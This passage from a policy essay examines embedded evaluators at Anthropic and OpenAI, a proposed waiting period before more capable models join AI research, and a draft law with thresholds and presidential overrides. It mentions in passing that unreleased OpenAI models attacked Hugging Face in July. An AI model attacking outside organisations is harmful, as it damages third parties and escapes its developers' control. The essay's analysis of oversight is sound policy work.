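The remaining candidates already work inside the companies. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Boero's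 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, announcing narrower agreements with METR and three other organizations. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two of OpenAI's assessors. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

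| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Like an employee's | Limited to agreed topics | A few models and selected internal tests |
| What they can publish | Their conclusions about risk | Two reports, but nothing based only on staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it | Findings on released models only |
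| What the company can redact | Some non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What they can say about the limits | Whether findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions affected their conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected their conclusions |

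The restriction on Transluce matters most for a trigger, because a threshold for automated AI research concerns models that a company uses internally, which Transluce can't discuss in public. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were also unreleased. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management would at least learn of a similar danger.

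Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security hole, since publishing it would help attackers. But a company can't fix the fact that its research has doubled in speed, so a delay would only postpone the response. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors.

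Anthropic's terms are better, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A bank can't revoke its supervisor's authority, because that authority comes from the law.

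Still, METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold in July. An evaluator can therefore contradict the company, even though no one has to act on its findings. Legislation could change that by guaranteeing evaluators access and sending their unredacted findings to the government. It could also put assessments on a fixed schedule, so that a company couldn't delay one until its results looked better. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed several companies together, in an exercise that METR designed to repeat periodically instead of tying it to product releases.

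### A wait before the next generation

An independent finding is of little use if AI has advanced further before officials can respond. In November Amodei proposed a waiting period to prevent AI from improving itself with no human involvement. The law he proposed, quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), would bar companies for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

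The wait starts automatically, and officials use the time to decide whether the new model needs a stronger response. How much they can learn by then depends on how fast the evaluators work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, or 78 days. A 60-day wait would have ended before METR finished, and a 90-day wait would have left officials 12 days to decide. Evaluators could save time by starting while the model is still being trained.

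A waiting period would delay AI progress less than it might seem, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence using the group's model. The two estimates aren't independent, and Lifland calls his own highly uncertain.

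The 126-day wait could still erase about half of the estimated American lead if China didn't adopt it. That is a reason to use the time to negotiate as well as to test.

Companies could also weaken the rule by improving their models in small steps. Ten improvements of 5 percent compound to 63 percent, yet each alone might not count as "significantly greater" capability. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that every small improvement triggers a wait. A better rule would compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, much as Nunn-McCurdy compares a program's cost with the original estimate.

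The wait would also end automatically unless officials acted in time. A stricter law could bar the model from AI research until officials approved it. That would keep a model from getting through because officials weren't paying attention, but a slow or hostile agency could then stop a company indefinitely without giving a reason.

Anthropic has begun experimenting with a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 14-day version would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Two weeks is too short for a review like METR's, but the experiment could show whether a company can keep a new model out of its own research.

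Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also postponed its next model by six weeks, to January. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Other research continues in the meantime, so stopping one training run causes a much shorter delay than keeping better models out of all AI research would.

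### The promise rebuilt

With these parts, the American promise to slow down "once AI does most AI research" could become the following law. It measures the speed of progress because skeptics can accept that indicator more easily than AI's share of the work. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | What the law would say |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The pace of AI progress at each leading company, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
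| Declarer | Evaluators with a legal right of access, who publish their conclusions and give Congress and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the full evidence |
| First stage | If they can't rule out that progress is 1.5 times as fast, the company keeps new models out of AI research for 90 days, and Washington asks Beijing to slow down too |
| Second stage | If progress is probably at least twice as fast, the company's largest training runs slow down after the 90 days, as long as inspectors confirm that China is slowing down too |
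| Override | The president can suspend the second stage for 90 days at a time by publishing reasons |
| Expiry | The two thresholds lapse after two years unless Congress renews them, but the evaluators keep measuring and reporting |

Suppose the alarm is true, and evaluators conclude that progress has more than doubled and that the next generation of models would be dangerous. The 90-day wait begins automatically, without a decision from the president. If China accepts a slowdown and inspectors are ready, the second stage follows. A president who wants to keep racing must then explain why the country should refuse a slowdown that its rival has accepted, and the excuse that slowing down would hand China the lead is much weaker.

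But inspectors may not be ready. If verification takes 18 months to build, as in the earlier example, 90 days is far too short unless the governments started well before the alarm. Without inspectors, the United States would have only the wait, which the law could let an agency extend. The wait also doesn't help if the company already uses the dangerous model.

Now suppose the alarm is false. One company's pace appears to have doubled, but only because its earlier models were better than their scores suggested, a possibility METR considered for Anthropic. The first stage still begins, and the company works with its old model while evaluators recheck the figures. If the new model would have made research 20 percent faster, the company takes 90 days to do what would have taken 75, a loss of about 15 days. That delay is tolerable for one mistake, but repeated false alarms would be a reason for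 Congress to change the thresholds when they came up for renewal.

A concealed breach is the hardest situation. An American company might use its best model in a project that evaluators don't know about. Evaluators would need a right of access to computing records and staff, as well as to the models the company shows them. As in the battleship case, the law could treat a refusal of access as crossing the threshold. A small number of evaluators could still miss a carefully hidden project.

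If China hides the breach, the United States may slow down because of a mistaken inspection. Suppose inspectors check every three months and each check has a 50% chance of catching a violation. A violation would still have a one-in-four chance of going undetected after six months. The law limits how long Washington slows down after inspectors find a violation, but it can't restore a lead lost before then. Chip counts and access to data centers therefore matter more to the design than the wording of the override.

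### Discretion with paperwork

Skeptics can object that this design leaves the decision to the president's discretion and only adds paperwork. Most weapons programs with overruns have survived, which suggests that officials can nearly always find reasons to continue. The president can indeed still refuse to slow down, so the design's value depends on how much the president stands to lose by refusing.

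The earlier invented example, in which missing a real danger does 10 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, can show how much. Here the slowdown is the default, the president has the better evidence available at the time, and refusing the slowdown hurts the president politically. The table shows the average loss to the country, not counting that political harm. For comparison, the average loss under the best rule with no override is 0.69.

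| Political cost of refusing | President who exaggerates the harm of false alarms fivefold | Unbiased president |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 units | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 1 unit | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 units | 0.59 | 0.80 |

Requiring paperwork to override the rule changes almost nothing if the paperwork is easy to complete. A political penalty of 2.5 units for overriding makes the biased president do better than the rule. But any penalty of 1 unit or more makes an unbiased president slow down every time, even when the evidence indicates that the research is safe. People therefore have good reason to oppose a large penalty if they trust the president and a small one if they don't.

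Written reasons are also useful apart from their political effects, because others can check them. An act-or-explain law would have required the Commerce Department to state its evidence when it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, and others could then have checked that evidence.

The greater danger is that overrides become routine, as Pakistan's certifications did. Congress could let a president override a slowdown once but require a vote to extend the override, so that extending it would be harder than issuing it. But lawmakers might approve extensions easily, as they did the wheat farmers' exemption in 1998.
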